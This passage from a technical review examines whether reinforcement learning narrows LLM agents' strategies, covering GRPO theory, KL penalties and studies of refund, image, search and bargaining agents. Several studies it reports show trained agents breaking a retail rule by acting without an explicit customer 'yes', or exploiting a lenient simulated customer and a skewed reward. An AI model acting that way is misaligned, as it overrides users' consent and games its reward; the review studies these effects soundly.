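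Narrowing to one strategy is therefore "inevitable" only if training continues indefinitely, so the word is misleading for any run that stops. How much an agent narrows before then depends heavily on how much it had to learn. An agent that starts with the same 60:40 split but a success rate of only 1% has a 97:3 split by the time it reaches 99% success, compared with 83:17 for one that starts at 50%. The model predicts the most severe narrowing on tasks that the agent almost always failed before RL and almost always completes afterwards.

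This model is still very simple. It gives each task its own scores, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across tasks, so learning to ask first on one refund may make asking first more likely on every refund.

A strategy can gain an early advantage simply because there are more ways to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent could reach one goal by 35 paths and another, equally rewarded, by 7. When trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus, the agent found both goals early on, but nearly all runs ended at the goal with 35 paths. A refund agent's strategy could have the same kind of advantage if it allows many phrasings and lets the agent do lookups in many different orders.

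To test their diagnosis, they divided each reward by the share of the group that had reached the same outcome, which cancels the factor $p_i$. On three sets of reasoning problems with many right answers (not agent tasks), a small language model trained with ordinary GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the possible answers. With the rescaled reward, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. This result is consistent with the feedback loop, but any method that gives extra reward for rare answers might find more of them, regardless of why they were rare.

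### Chance and the loss of rare strategies

The equations describe the average update, but real training uses a few runs at a time, so chance can make an even split uneven. Suppose two strategies each account for half the runs and both always succeed. A basic *policy-gradient* method, which makes rewarded runs more likely without first subtracting the average reward, updates on a single run at a learning rate of 1. The strategy in that run gains 0.5 on its score and the other loses 0.5, so the split becomes 73:27. If many developers repeated this, each strategy would pull ahead for half of them, so neither would gain on average. But every developer's agent would become less varied, with its PCMD falling from 0.50 to 0.39.

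Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of points, much as an agent finds a workable sequence of tool calls. Once a model trained by basic policy gradient stops making mistakes, each further update leaves its spread over the valid next steps, on average, no more even than before. In their experiments, a very small language model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and kept losing variety until it produced only one path for each problem. Its accuracy on new problems fell as training continued.

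GRPO is less exposed to this, because the drift can continue only in groups with both successes and failures. At a 99% success rate, about 15% of groups of 16 runs still contain at least one failure, so the drift slows but doesn't stop.

Rare strategies are also missing from most groups. A strategy used in 1% of runs appears in about 15% of groups of 16, and one used in 0.1% of runs appears in fewer than 2%. When a rare strategy is missing from a mixed group, GRPO does not change its score but raises the scores of the successful strategies that did appear. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a strategy's score shrinks towards zero as its probability does. A rare strategy is therefore hard to recover unless the developer stores old successes and trains on them again. Larger groups helped little in their tests, which did not involve agents. Increasing the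 group from 16 runs to 24 changed average PCMD from 0.004 to 0.008.

### What a KL penalty should preserve

Sinha and colleagues' theorem applies to training that maximises expected reward alone. A KL penalty changes what training is trying to maximise. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

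and exactly one policy maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what it implies when the reward is only pass or fail. Every correct output has its reference probability multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them stays as it was. Without a penalty, infinitely many policies share the top score, including one that always gives the same correct answer. As the penalty becomes very weak, its optimum approaches one particular member of that set, the reference model with its failures removed.

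With a penalty of $\beta = 0.455$, the refund agent's optimal policy is 54% asking, 36% working it out and 10% failure. The success rate is then 90%, with the successes still split 60:40. In the table above, training without a penalty reached the same success rate with a split of 69:31.

This protection depends on the rewards being exactly equal. If strategy $i$ earns slightly more than strategy $j$, then

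$$\frac{\pi^*(i)}{\pi^*(j)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)} \, e^{(r_i - r_j)/\beta}$$

With a gap of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.01$, the last factor is $e^5$, or about 148. An even split becomes 99.3% to 0.7%. Even if the reference model had used the higher-reward strategy in only 10% of its runs, the optimal policy would use it in 94%.

Gaps of this size could easily arise with agents. A judge might prefer one tone of voice, or 5% more customers might abandon the conversation when the agent asks a question, however well it asks. The second case is a real difference in quality, so the developer wants some shift towards the better strategy. But under the formula, even a slight preference leads to near-total commitment to one strategy when the penalty is weak.

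The formula also assumes that training uses the reward of every possible run. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider the case where training uses only the rewards of sampled runs and counts all others as zero. Correct runs that were likely in the base model are more likely to be sampled, and so to receive credit, which they call *selection bias*. In eight runs, a strategy with a probability of 30% appears at least once 94% of the time, while one with a probability of 1% appears 8% of the time. If only the first appears, the optimum is the same as if the second had failed.

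Gai and colleagues also describe a *reinforcement bias*. When all the rewards are known, a correct run gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. Proportional gains leave the ratios between correct runs unchanged, so this bias is not a second cause of narrowing. If one run rises from 0.30 to 0.54 and another from 0.20 to 0.36, the first has gained more, but the split is still 60:40. In their model, the narrowing comes from the missing samples.

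### Why training may miss the optimum

Dymetman gives another reason not to rely on the penalty. A language model may be unable to represent the reference model with its failures removed, because doing so requires coordinating choices across a whole output. Putting nearly all the probability on one correct output is much easier. When $\beta$ is small, the objective gives far more weight to the success rate than to closeness to the reference model. In one small example, a policy that is 98% correct and puts 88% of its probability on a single output scores higher than one that is 93% correct and close to the ideal spread.

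Dymetman shows the effect in a toy experiment where the outputs are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 strings are correct. The model sees only the previous symbol when it writes the next one, so it cannot check the last symbol against the first. Its safest option is to repeat one symbol throughout. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, it puts 97% on 000 alone. In the ideal solution, the six correct strings that mix symbols would have about 49% of the probability. The same restricted model could have come much closer to that solution, but training on the objective moved it away.

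The model also collapsed when it could see both previous symbols and so could represent the ideal solution exactly. Strong early pressure towards correctness drove it to a single output before it could get close to the optimum. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the problem.

Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction and does not prove that it holds for real language models. The part about limited models seems less worrying for a refund agent, because a large model can easily represent "ask in 60% of runs, work it out in 40%". It may matter more in long tasks, where an agent must stay consistent with choices it made many steps earlier. The part about the route training takes applies to models of any capacity. A formula for the optimum does little to describe an agent whose training stops early or never gets near that optimum.

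### Learning the value of each step

The feedback loop depends on how policy gradient learns, and other kinds of RL need not have it. *Q-learning* estimates a value for each possible next step, which is the reward for taking it plus the value of the best step after it. If the agent tries a step more often, it updates that estimate more often and learns the value faster, but the updates still move the estimate towards the same number.

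Wang and colleagues compared Q-learning with policy gradient on their path-finding problems. In their analysis, Q-learning gives a value of 1 to every step that is both allowed and on a path to the target, so equally useful steps end up equally likely. For this to happen, the agent must keep exploring all the options and receive *process rewards*, which score individual steps. Here the agent earned a point for reaching the target and lost one for each move along a connection that did not exist. With those rewards, Q-learning roughly matched policy gradient on the training problems, did significantly better on new ones, and kept more variety. When the only reward was for a valid complete path, the values no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

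That condition is a serious obstacle for agents rewarded only for the final state of a database. A refund agent would need separate rewards for steps such as checking the payment method. Equal values also do not guarantee good behaviour. A step that is allowed but does not lead to the goal has a value of 0, so at a temperature of 1 a useful step is only $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. The experiments used a single-layer model, and most tests used a network of 100 points.

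In the same setting, a stronger KL penalty on policy gradient training preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy, as expected. The penalty also made it harder for the model to adopt a valid step that the base model had rarely used, so it helps most when the base model is already fairly good.

### When the reward has a favourite style

All of these arguments assume that strategies deserving equal rewards mostly get them. Tong and colleagues question this. They argue that reward models give some styles of interaction higher scores, for example because of length or phrasing, and that GRPO treats this gap as a difference in quality when it compares several styles within one group. Their method, ARC, compares only within one style at a time.

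They divide an agent's behaviour into four families, which contain nine more specific strategies:

| Family | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Progress Update | Calls tools in sequence or in parallel, reports between steps, works silently when the steps don't matter to the user, or recovers from a failed tool |
| Clarify First | Asks for missing or ambiguous information before calling any tool |
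| Alignment Check | Restates the request and waits for confirmation before an irreversible action, or sets out options for the user to choose from |
| Direct Answer | Answers without tools |

The families are broad. An agent that reports after every step and one that says nothing until the end both belong to Progress Update.

The argument for ARC starts by splitting the reward for a run into a part that depends on its strategy, $\mu_s$, and random variation around it. If the first part has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$ and the second $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$, then in a group of $N$ runs the variance of an advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is

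$$\operatorname{Var}[A_i] = (\sigma^2_{\text{inter}} + \sigma^2_{\text{intra}})\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If all the runs follow the same strategy, $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$ is zero. Sampling more runs from a mixed group does not remove it. GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four refund runs are equally good, but the judge gives 0.81 to the two in which the agent sent progress updates and 0.80 to the two in which it asked a question. The advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if two runs had succeeded and two had failed.

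The theorem treats differences between strategies as noise, but sometimes they are information. When a detail is missing, for example, asking is better than guessing, and an agent would learn this by comparing the two strategies. ARC gives up this comparison and relies on labels to match strategies to situations. Two language models label each training example with a plausible family of strategies, and people settle the uncertain cases. The prompt for all eight runs in the group then includes an instruction to follow that family. After training, the developers remove the instruction and the agent chooses for itself.

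Tong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on five sets of airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ-bench and τ²-Bench. In the main experiment, ARC raised GRPO's average success rate from 33.4% to 41.7%. On τ-bench's retail tasks it went from 40.3% to 50.0%, and on the airline tasks from 31.3% to 44.0%. The gains were smaller when they repeated training with three random seeds:

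| Training method | Average success without ARC | Average success with ARC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| PPO | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| DAPO | 34.7% | 34.8% |

The averages over three seeds are better evidence, and they support a modest benefit for two of the three methods, but they fit the explanation less well. PPO, an older RL method, gained the most, even though it normally compares a run with a learned prediction of its reward rather than with other runs in a group. DAPO, which does compare runs within a group, gained almost nothing.

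Another test by Tong and colleagues casts doubt on the same point. They replaced half of the strategy instructions with randomly chosen wrong ones. The runs in each group still shared an instruction, so comparisons within a group should have stayed about as fair. But average success dropped from 41.7% to 35.0%, close to the 33.4% of ordinary GRPO. This suggests that much of the benefit came from telling the agent which strategy suited the situation. However, the evidence comes from only one training run, and an agent may follow an unsuitable instruction less consistently, which would again mix strategies within a group.

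A direct measurement of the reward variation was inconclusive. The ratio of $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$ to $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$ was higher under GRPO (0.42) than under ARC (0.07), as the theory predicts, but the 95% interval for GRPO ran from 0.002 to 3.0. The interval is wide because few groups contained more than one strategy. If the agent rarely mixed strategies within a task, unfair comparisons between strategies can have affected only a small part of its training.

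The reward in these experiments had a source of bias besides the judge's preferences. A run could earn full marks, and the judge's score for its answer counted, only if its tool calls exactly matched those of a reference response. An agent that asked a sensible question where the reference response called a tool would lose reward even with a neutral judge. ARC's instructions would reduce that mismatch too, because the labellers saw the reference response when they chose the strategy.

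ARC might preserve strategic variety, or it might only produce a more capable agent with one habitual style. Tong and colleagues report how often each strategy appears in the training data, where Progress Update makes up 75.3% of the RL examples and Alignment Check 2.5%. They do not report how often any trained agent uses each strategy, with or without ARC, so their results do not establish that GRPO narrowed the agent's behaviour or that ARC prevented this.

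## Evidence that trained agents narrow

Several research groups recorded how agents behaved during RL in image analysis, customer service, AI research and bargaining games. Most of these agents ended up using fewer strategies. This is a loss of acceptable variety only if the abandoned strategies worked about as well as the one that remained, so learning to stop using a useless tool doesn't count.

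### A tool the agent could do without

The most thorough evidence concerns an agent that answers questions about photographs. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started from Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that can answer from the whole picture or first zoom in on part of it. Supervised fine-tuning and RL had already taught it to zoom. They trained it further with DAPO, an RL algorithm, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space, such as which way a person is facing. Before this training, the agent used zoom in about 20% of its runs. After 80 training steps, it did so in about 2%, while its accuracy on a separate benchmark of 5,250 questions rose from 54.5% to 59.2%.

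The fall also occurred with a larger dataset of 6,000 questions from another source, where the share of runs with zooming went from about 40% to nearly zero. A different agent, which had several visual tools for answering questions about medical images, also used them less and less.

To find out whether zooming had been worth keeping, Kim and colleagues trained the same starting model in other ways:

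| Training | Runs with zooming at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Zooming banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used zooming | 100% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary RL with an entropy bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |

The agent that always zoomed was only 0.7 points more accurate than the one that almost never did. That gap is too small to mean much, because the automatic grader disagreed with human checkers on 2.3% of one agent's answers and 6.25% of the other's. Zooming was therefore about as accurate as answering directly, but it took more steps and computation. An operator who pays for both would probably welcome an agent that zooms less. Zooming could still matter on a few questions without noticeably changing the average, but the most accurate agent had also nearly stopped zooming.

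Zooming did seem to help during training. Banning it from the start lowered the score by 1.1 points, and an agent trained with both the ban and the entropy bonus reached only 57.8%. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which builders need during construction and then remove.

It is less clear why the agent dropped a strategy that worked. The reward depended only on the answer, and runs that exceeded the step limit did not count as failures. The feedback loop described earlier explains little by itself. On a single task whose success rate rises from 54.5% to 59.2%, the loop would shrink a strategy's share of successes from 20% to about 19%. Accuracy on the training questions may have risen more than that, which would strengthen the loop. Zooming may also have earned less reward on those questions, or the model may have learned one general habit from all of them. Kim and colleagues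 suspect that training favours the shorter route to an answer, but they do not claim to have established the cause.

Rewarding tool use kept the agent zooming, far more often than with ordinary RL, but did not lead it to zoom in on more varied regions. Part-way through training, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 runs per question and measured how much the zoomed regions overlapped, as the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The average overlap was 0.55 with ordinary RL, 0.56 with the tool-use bonus and 0.49 with the entropy bonus.

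They also found that the model's uncertainty lay mostly in the reasoning it wrote before zooming, and much less in the coordinates it then chose. Because the reasoning largely determines where the model looks, action entropy measured after the reasoning could be low even if separate runs, with different reasoning, zoomed in on very different places.

### Questions the reward did not pay for

Reinforcement learning can remove a strategy from a customer service agent even when the rules require it. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 80 retail tasks from τ²-Bench. During training, a simulated customer answered every question clearly. In some tests, the researchers replaced sentences in the customer's replies with a marker meaning "inaudible".

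When the customer's "yes" was lost, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained model went ahead 78% of the time. Training also raised the model's success rate with clear customers from 46.7% to 53.9%, so the trained model was the better agent by the benchmark's measure.

Asking again was the acceptable strategy, because the retail policy requires an explicit yes and the agent had not received one. Training moved the agent from following the rule to breaking it, which is worse than narrowing among acceptable strategies. Bao and colleagues trace the change to a reward that checks only the final state of the database. Nothing in training taught the agent to wait, either, since the customer's answer always arrived. The result covers one model in one retail setting, and they do not report how many cases the percentages are based on.

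Some kinds of questions remained common. Another copy of the model trained with customers whose sentences were lost 40% of the time. When an order number, address or similar detail went missing during that training, the model asked for it in 76% of cases. Asking for a missing order number affects the reward because the agent may be unable to finish the task without it, while asking for a lost "yes" has no effect on the reward if the customer had agreed.

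The second agent also got its customers to talk more. In tests with clear customers, the customers spoke 28.7 sentences per conversation with it and 19.1 with the agent that had trained with clear customers. Two developers using the same model and algorithm could produce agents with different habits if their simulated customers differ.

Bao and colleagues also trained agents on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking hotels and trains. They don't report how often these agents acted without confirmation, but they did find a different kind of repetition. Agents trained with GRPO and unclear customers made exactly the same tool call more than once in about 70% of their training conversations. Those conversations scored 35 to 38, compared with 53 to 61 for the rest. This is weak evidence of narrowing, because there is no matching figure from before training, and repeating a failed call is not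 a strategy worth preserving anyway.

A reward for asking questions can go wrong in the other direction. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to put questions to the customer on the agent's behalf in τ-bench. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G^*$ a description of what the customer really wants, $L$ tokens long, the reward is

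$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\right]$$

The question earns a positive reward if the exchange makes the true goal look more probable to the model. Asking nothing earns zero.

Deng and colleagues report, without giving figures, that in preliminary runs the model quickly settled on one kind of question, repeatedly asking whether the customer would like to add anything else. The simulated customer was so cooperative that it responded by revealing the next part of its goal, so the vague question earned high rewards. It did not work in more complex situations where the agent needed a particular detail.

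Here RL selected the strategy that worked best against that simulated customer, rather than picking arbitrarily among equals, but everywhere else that strategy was worse than the specific questions it displaced. Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by training with a stricter customer, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all". The model then asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent's average success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. The higher success rate suggests that the agent mostly dropped questions that had not helped, although the number of questions alone would make it look like another agent losing its willingness to ask.

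In one of their worked examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking which payment method to use earns a reward of 0.65, while asking the customer to confirm the exchange earns −0.05, even though the retail policy requires confirmation before any exchange. The customer's "yes" gives permission but tells the agent almost nothing new about what the customer wants. A reward for information will therefore tend to discourage asking for confirmation unless the developer rewards that separately.

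### Safe ideas and greedy bargains

In other cases, the surviving strategy clearly earned more reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model proposes research ideas and another codes and runs the experiments. They used GRPO to train only the proposer, Qwen3-30B, so the evidence concerns one component of a research agent. The proposer's task was to improve a program that trains a small language model.

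The proposer produced 128 ideas in each round. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of them in the first round and 119 in round 68. The two changes were swapping one method of rescaling the network's internal values for another and averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

An idea's reward was 1 divided by the resulting model's prediction error, or 0 if the code failed to run. The unmodified program had an error of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best improvement that Si and colleagues found by other means had an error of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. Matching that improvement would therefore raise the reward by only 0.011, while code that failed to run would lower it by 0.307, so the reward favored simple ideas.

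The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. If every idea that ran did about as well as the unmodified program, the share that ran would have risen from 63% to 80%, with no improvement in the ideas themselves. The best idea in each round did not clearly improve during training. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, and the proposer's reasoning became much shorter as training went on.

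The counts of 51 and 119 include ideas that failed, so they probably overstate the narrowing among successful ones. If about 63% of the first round's ideas ran, including all 51 simple ones, the two simple changes already made up about 63% of that round's successes. An increase from 63% to more than 90% is still large.

The abandoned ideas did worse on average. Si and colleagues argue that research depends on the best idea rather than the average one, so a developer should accept many failures for an occasional breakthrough. That is a good argument against the reward they used. However, the best result per round didn't fall, so there is no direct evidence that the proposer gave up better ideas than it kept.

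Bargaining games pose a different problem, because a strategy's value depends on what the other player does. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to play three repeated games against themselves. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the other two, the players divided items they valued differently. With ordinary RL, every model ended up playing greedily in all three games.

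In Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. In any round a coin may be worth ten times as much to one player as to the other, so both gain in the long run if they take turns letting the other take the coins. The trained agents told each other honestly how much they valued the coins and then each claimed all of them.

Piche and colleagues also trained cooperative agents by the same method, except that each agent's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The average payoffs per round were:

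| Agent | Against a greedy agent | Against a cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Cooperative | 17.5 | 49.9 |

The greedy agent earns more than the cooperative one would, whichever opponent it meets. Unconditional cooperation was therefore a worse strategy for an agent rewarded only for its own payoff. But two greedy agents earn little more than half of what two cooperative ones do.

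Ordinary RL did not find the better strategy of mostly cooperating but retaliating against greed. Piche and colleagues trained agents that play this way, using a modified algorithm that accounts for how one player's choices affect the other's. These agents averaged 41.6 points against each other and 26.2 against greedy agents. Compared with what greedy agents score against each other, that is about 14 points more in the first case and 1.3 points less in the second.

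The claim that RL removed cooperation is only partly right. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the greedy level and then fell. In the two division games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play, so they may have had little cooperation to lose. Switching to summed rewards produced cooperative agents, which suggests that the greed came more from the reward than from RL itself.

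### When the agent also stops working

Training can also leave an agent both repetitive and worse at its task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the *Echo Trap* in *RAGEN*, the predecessor of the RAGEN-2 study described earlier. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a box-pushing puzzle, navigation on slippery ice, and a game of choosing between two uncertain payoffs, and a 3-billion-parameter model on shopping on a simulated website.

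In the payoff game, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might imply and which one would pay more. Later it gave nearly the same response every time. Performance in the payoff game and the box-pushing puzzle improved early in training and then collapsed. Training on the shopping task went well with both RL algorithms. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model was already good at shopping, but the model used for shopping was also six times larger, so its size could instead explain the result.

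In the template collapse described in RAGEN-2, reasoning hardly depends on the task but still varies between runs. In the Echo Trap, that variation disappears too. However, the clearest description of this change comes from the payoff game, a single-step task, rather than from an agent acting over many steps.

Wang and colleagues treat a fall in the spread of rewards as an early warning. On the ice task with one algorithm, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and average reward collapsed at step 90. This may be a useful alarm for failing training, but it doesn't measure strategic variety. With a pass-or-fail reward and success rate $P$, the standard deviation of the reward is

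$$\sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

which is zero for an agent that always succeeds, whether it uses one strategy or ten. Entropy was an ambiguous sign as well. In the payoff game and the box-pushing puzzle, training with GRPO often went wrong as entropy rose rapidly or moved erratically. Effective training usually brought a slow, steady decline.

The surviving behaviour in these runs was worse than what it replaced. The Echo Trap is therefore good evidence that RL can make an agent repetitive, but not that RL eliminates strategies that work equally well.

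### Tasks whose answers really are equal

The cleanest test of narrowing is ModeBench, an October 2026 benchmark from d'Aliberti and colleagues. Its tasks involve no interaction, and the model gives one short response with no explanation. But a program can verify that every counted solution is correct, and on some tasks no solution seems better than another. For example, if a map has six valid colourings, all six are equally good.

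Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on five kinds of task with three RL methods, and repeated each combination of task and method five times. PCMD, the probability that two correct responses use different solutions, fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Smaller models showed the same pattern. The 15 results are not fully independent, since the three methods start from the same model and use the same test problems, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent declines.

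The largest drop was in the Python task. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with a GRPO variant, it did so on as few as 22 of the same problems. Greater accuracy alone would normally have raised that number.

Some of the lost variety may have had little value. In the Python task, different solutions return different valid factors of the same numbers, and few users would care which they got. In the equation task, some sequences of steps may be longer than others, so a model that drops the longer ones may have improved. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an additional solution can pass the check and still be riskier or more expensive. Graph colouring is the best test of whether RL discards solutions that are as good as the ones it keeps.

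d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. On the first three difficulty levels, these models answered 99.1% of the problems correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.23. This is the variety of a model with about 1.3 equally common solutions per problem. The most varied of the models with under 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, or about 2.3 solutions, but answered only 27.3% of its problems.

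OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was especially uniform. It coloured 128 of the harder maps eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. Any two of its answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time. More attempts added little variety. On the Python problems, which have several hundred solutions on average, 512 attempts produced between one and four different ones.

These figures can't establish whether RL narrowed the frontier models, because d'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished models, with no checkpoint from before RL. The concentration could have come from pretraining or SFT, and the Olmo 3 results showed that SFT can cause most of the loss. The small models can't replace an earlier checkpoint, since they differ from the frontier models in size, data and ability, and their PCMD covers only the problems they solved at least twice. The reasoning that frontier models do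 before answering doesn't offer a simple explanation either. Switching it off lowered accuracy in every model tested this way, but the effect on PCMD differed from model to model.

### From solved tasks to unsolved ones

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that a loss of variety on solved mathematics problems spreads to unsolved ones. This is a reason to doubt that narrowing on mastered tasks is harmless, since an agent may also try fewer approaches elsewhere.

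GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails, so the effect on unsolved problems must carry over from training on other problems. The model lost some of its chance of finding a correct answer later, but it did not lose any acceptable strategies, since none of the answers it stopped trying had been found to be correct.

Bao and colleagues' results with refund agents suggest that habits from training can carry over in customer service too. The agent trained on conversations with clear customers, where going ahead was fine, usually went ahead even when it should have asked again.

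## Evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, and why studies disagree

RL can preserve the variety of an agent's strategies. Before training, an agent may use one failing routine in most of its runs and succeed in only a few, using several better approaches. If training shifts probability from the failing routine to all of those approaches, the agent becomes more capable and no less varied. Several groups report results like this for agents that search, call tools or question their users.

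### A search agent that kept its variety

The most direct evidence comes from a small search agent. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it one tool, which searches ten paragraphs and returns the best match. Two of the ten contain the facts the agent needs. For *comparison* questions, the agent can look up the two facts independently. For *bridge* questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, it has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

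The study trained two copies of the model on the same 200 problems. One copy learned by SFT from a single example trajectory per problem. The other learned by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, plus a KL penalty. Each copy then attempted 100 new questions of each kind, 64 times per question, at a temperature of 0.7.

To measure variety, they recorded the ordered list of search queries in each run and counted how many different lists appeared, ignoring capitals, spacing and surrounding punctuation. The results for bridge questions, with up to five rounds of search per run, were:

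| | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct query sequences in 64 runs (mean) | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| Distinct query sequences in 64 runs (median) | 44 | 51 | 10 |
| Success rate of a single run | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Questions solved at least once in 64 runs | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The last two rows come from a measure that Zhai and colleagues call PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds when each run may use the tool at most $T$ times. If $c_T$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded under that limit, the estimate is

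$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c_T}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Varying the number of attempts ($k$) and the number of searches per run ($T$) separately shows how much each one helps. Without searches, the untrained model solved 3% of the bridge questions in 64 attempts. With two searches per run it solved 76%, and further searches added almost nothing.

Earlier work on mathematics found that an RL-trained model loses its advantage over its base model when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. The search agent instead did slightly worse than the untrained model with one attempt per question, matched it with about four, and was 4 points ahead with 64. It solved five bridge questions that the untrained model never solved, and failed one that the untrained model had solved. The SFT copy gained three questions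 and lost seven.

Zhai and colleagues argue that RL shifted probability among plans the model already had, while SFT replaced those plans with a narrow set of imitations. In all five new successes, they found that the untrained model's first search had turned up the linking name, but the model then asked the same question again, wrote an overly specific query or picked the wrong name. The RL agent copied the right name into its second search.

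### Different queries can carry out the same strategy

That description of the five successes also gives reason to doubt that the query counts measure strategies. Both models found the linking name and searched for it, and the RL agent did this better. "Director of Film X" and "who directed Film X" would count as two sequences, although they are two wordings of the same step. Differences in wording can be badly misleading, as in Karouzos and colleagues' short stories, where variety of wording rose while variety of meaning fell.

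The count also includes failed runs. The untrained model succeeded in 36.3% of its runs on bridge questions, or about 23 out of 64. Those 23 runs can contain at most 23 different query sequences, so on average at least 17 of its 40.1 sequences appeared only in failed runs. The RL agent had about 21 successes per question, so at least 24 of its 45.5 sequences appeared only in failed runs. The whole increase from 40.1 to 45.5 could therefore come from sequences that appeared only in failed runs.

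Zhai and colleagues also report that 83.9% of the RL agent's query sequences never appeared in the untrained model's runs on the same question, compared with 97.7% for the SFT copy. The difference between the two copies is informative, but the 83.9% is harder to interpret by itself, because a model that produces 40 different sequences in 64 runs would also produce many new ones in its next 64.

Two features of the experiment made narrowing unlikely. First, the agent had to keep searching because it could answer almost no bridge questions otherwise. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' image agent, which nearly stopped zooming, could answer about as well from the whole picture. Second, RL did not raise the search agent's single-run success on bridge questions. The feedback loop described earlier narrows an agent most when it learns to do something it used to fail at, so we would expect little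 narrowing here. Success on comparison questions did rise, from 18.6% to 27.8%, but the query counts cover only bridge questions.

The gain in solved questions is small too. If RL made no difference to which questions the agent could solve, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. A checkpoint saved 150 training steps before the end solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the untrained model. The evidence that RL and SFT differ is stronger. The RL agent solved nine bridge questions that the SFT copy did not and missed one that the copy solved, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. These results all come from one model using one tool at one temperature.

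### Tool use across hundreds of tasks

A second result avoids the problem of wording. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training tasks from 373 working tools, most of which query or process data in finance, medicine, biology and academic research. They ran the tools first and wrote questions from the results, so every task had a solution and a checkable answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on 48,000 example trajectories with SFT, then on 3,200 further tasks with GRPO.

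They described each run by its *tool-call graph*, which records which calls depended on the results of earlier ones. A run that fetches two share prices and then compares them has a different graph from one that fetches a company's name and uses it to find a share price. They counted the different graphs, then counted again using a coarser version that records only whether each tool fetches or processes information. Over 100 steps of RL, accuracy rose and so did the number of different graphs, by both counts and in all four specialist domains.

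Chen and colleagues conclude that RL reinforced a wider set of working tool-use patterns and that the agent did not collapse to one routine. The second claim is well supported, because an agent that had learned to search, browse and answer regardless of the question could not have produced this increase.

But each count covers a batch of 512 tasks, so it measures variety across tasks. An agent with only one plan for each task could produce 512 different graphs and still have a PCMD of zero. A graph with more calls can also take more shapes, so the count may rise just because runs get longer. And the training included an entropy loss, which developers usually add to keep a model's choices spread out, so the result may not hold for GRPO without one.

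### A re-analysis that found no consistent collapse

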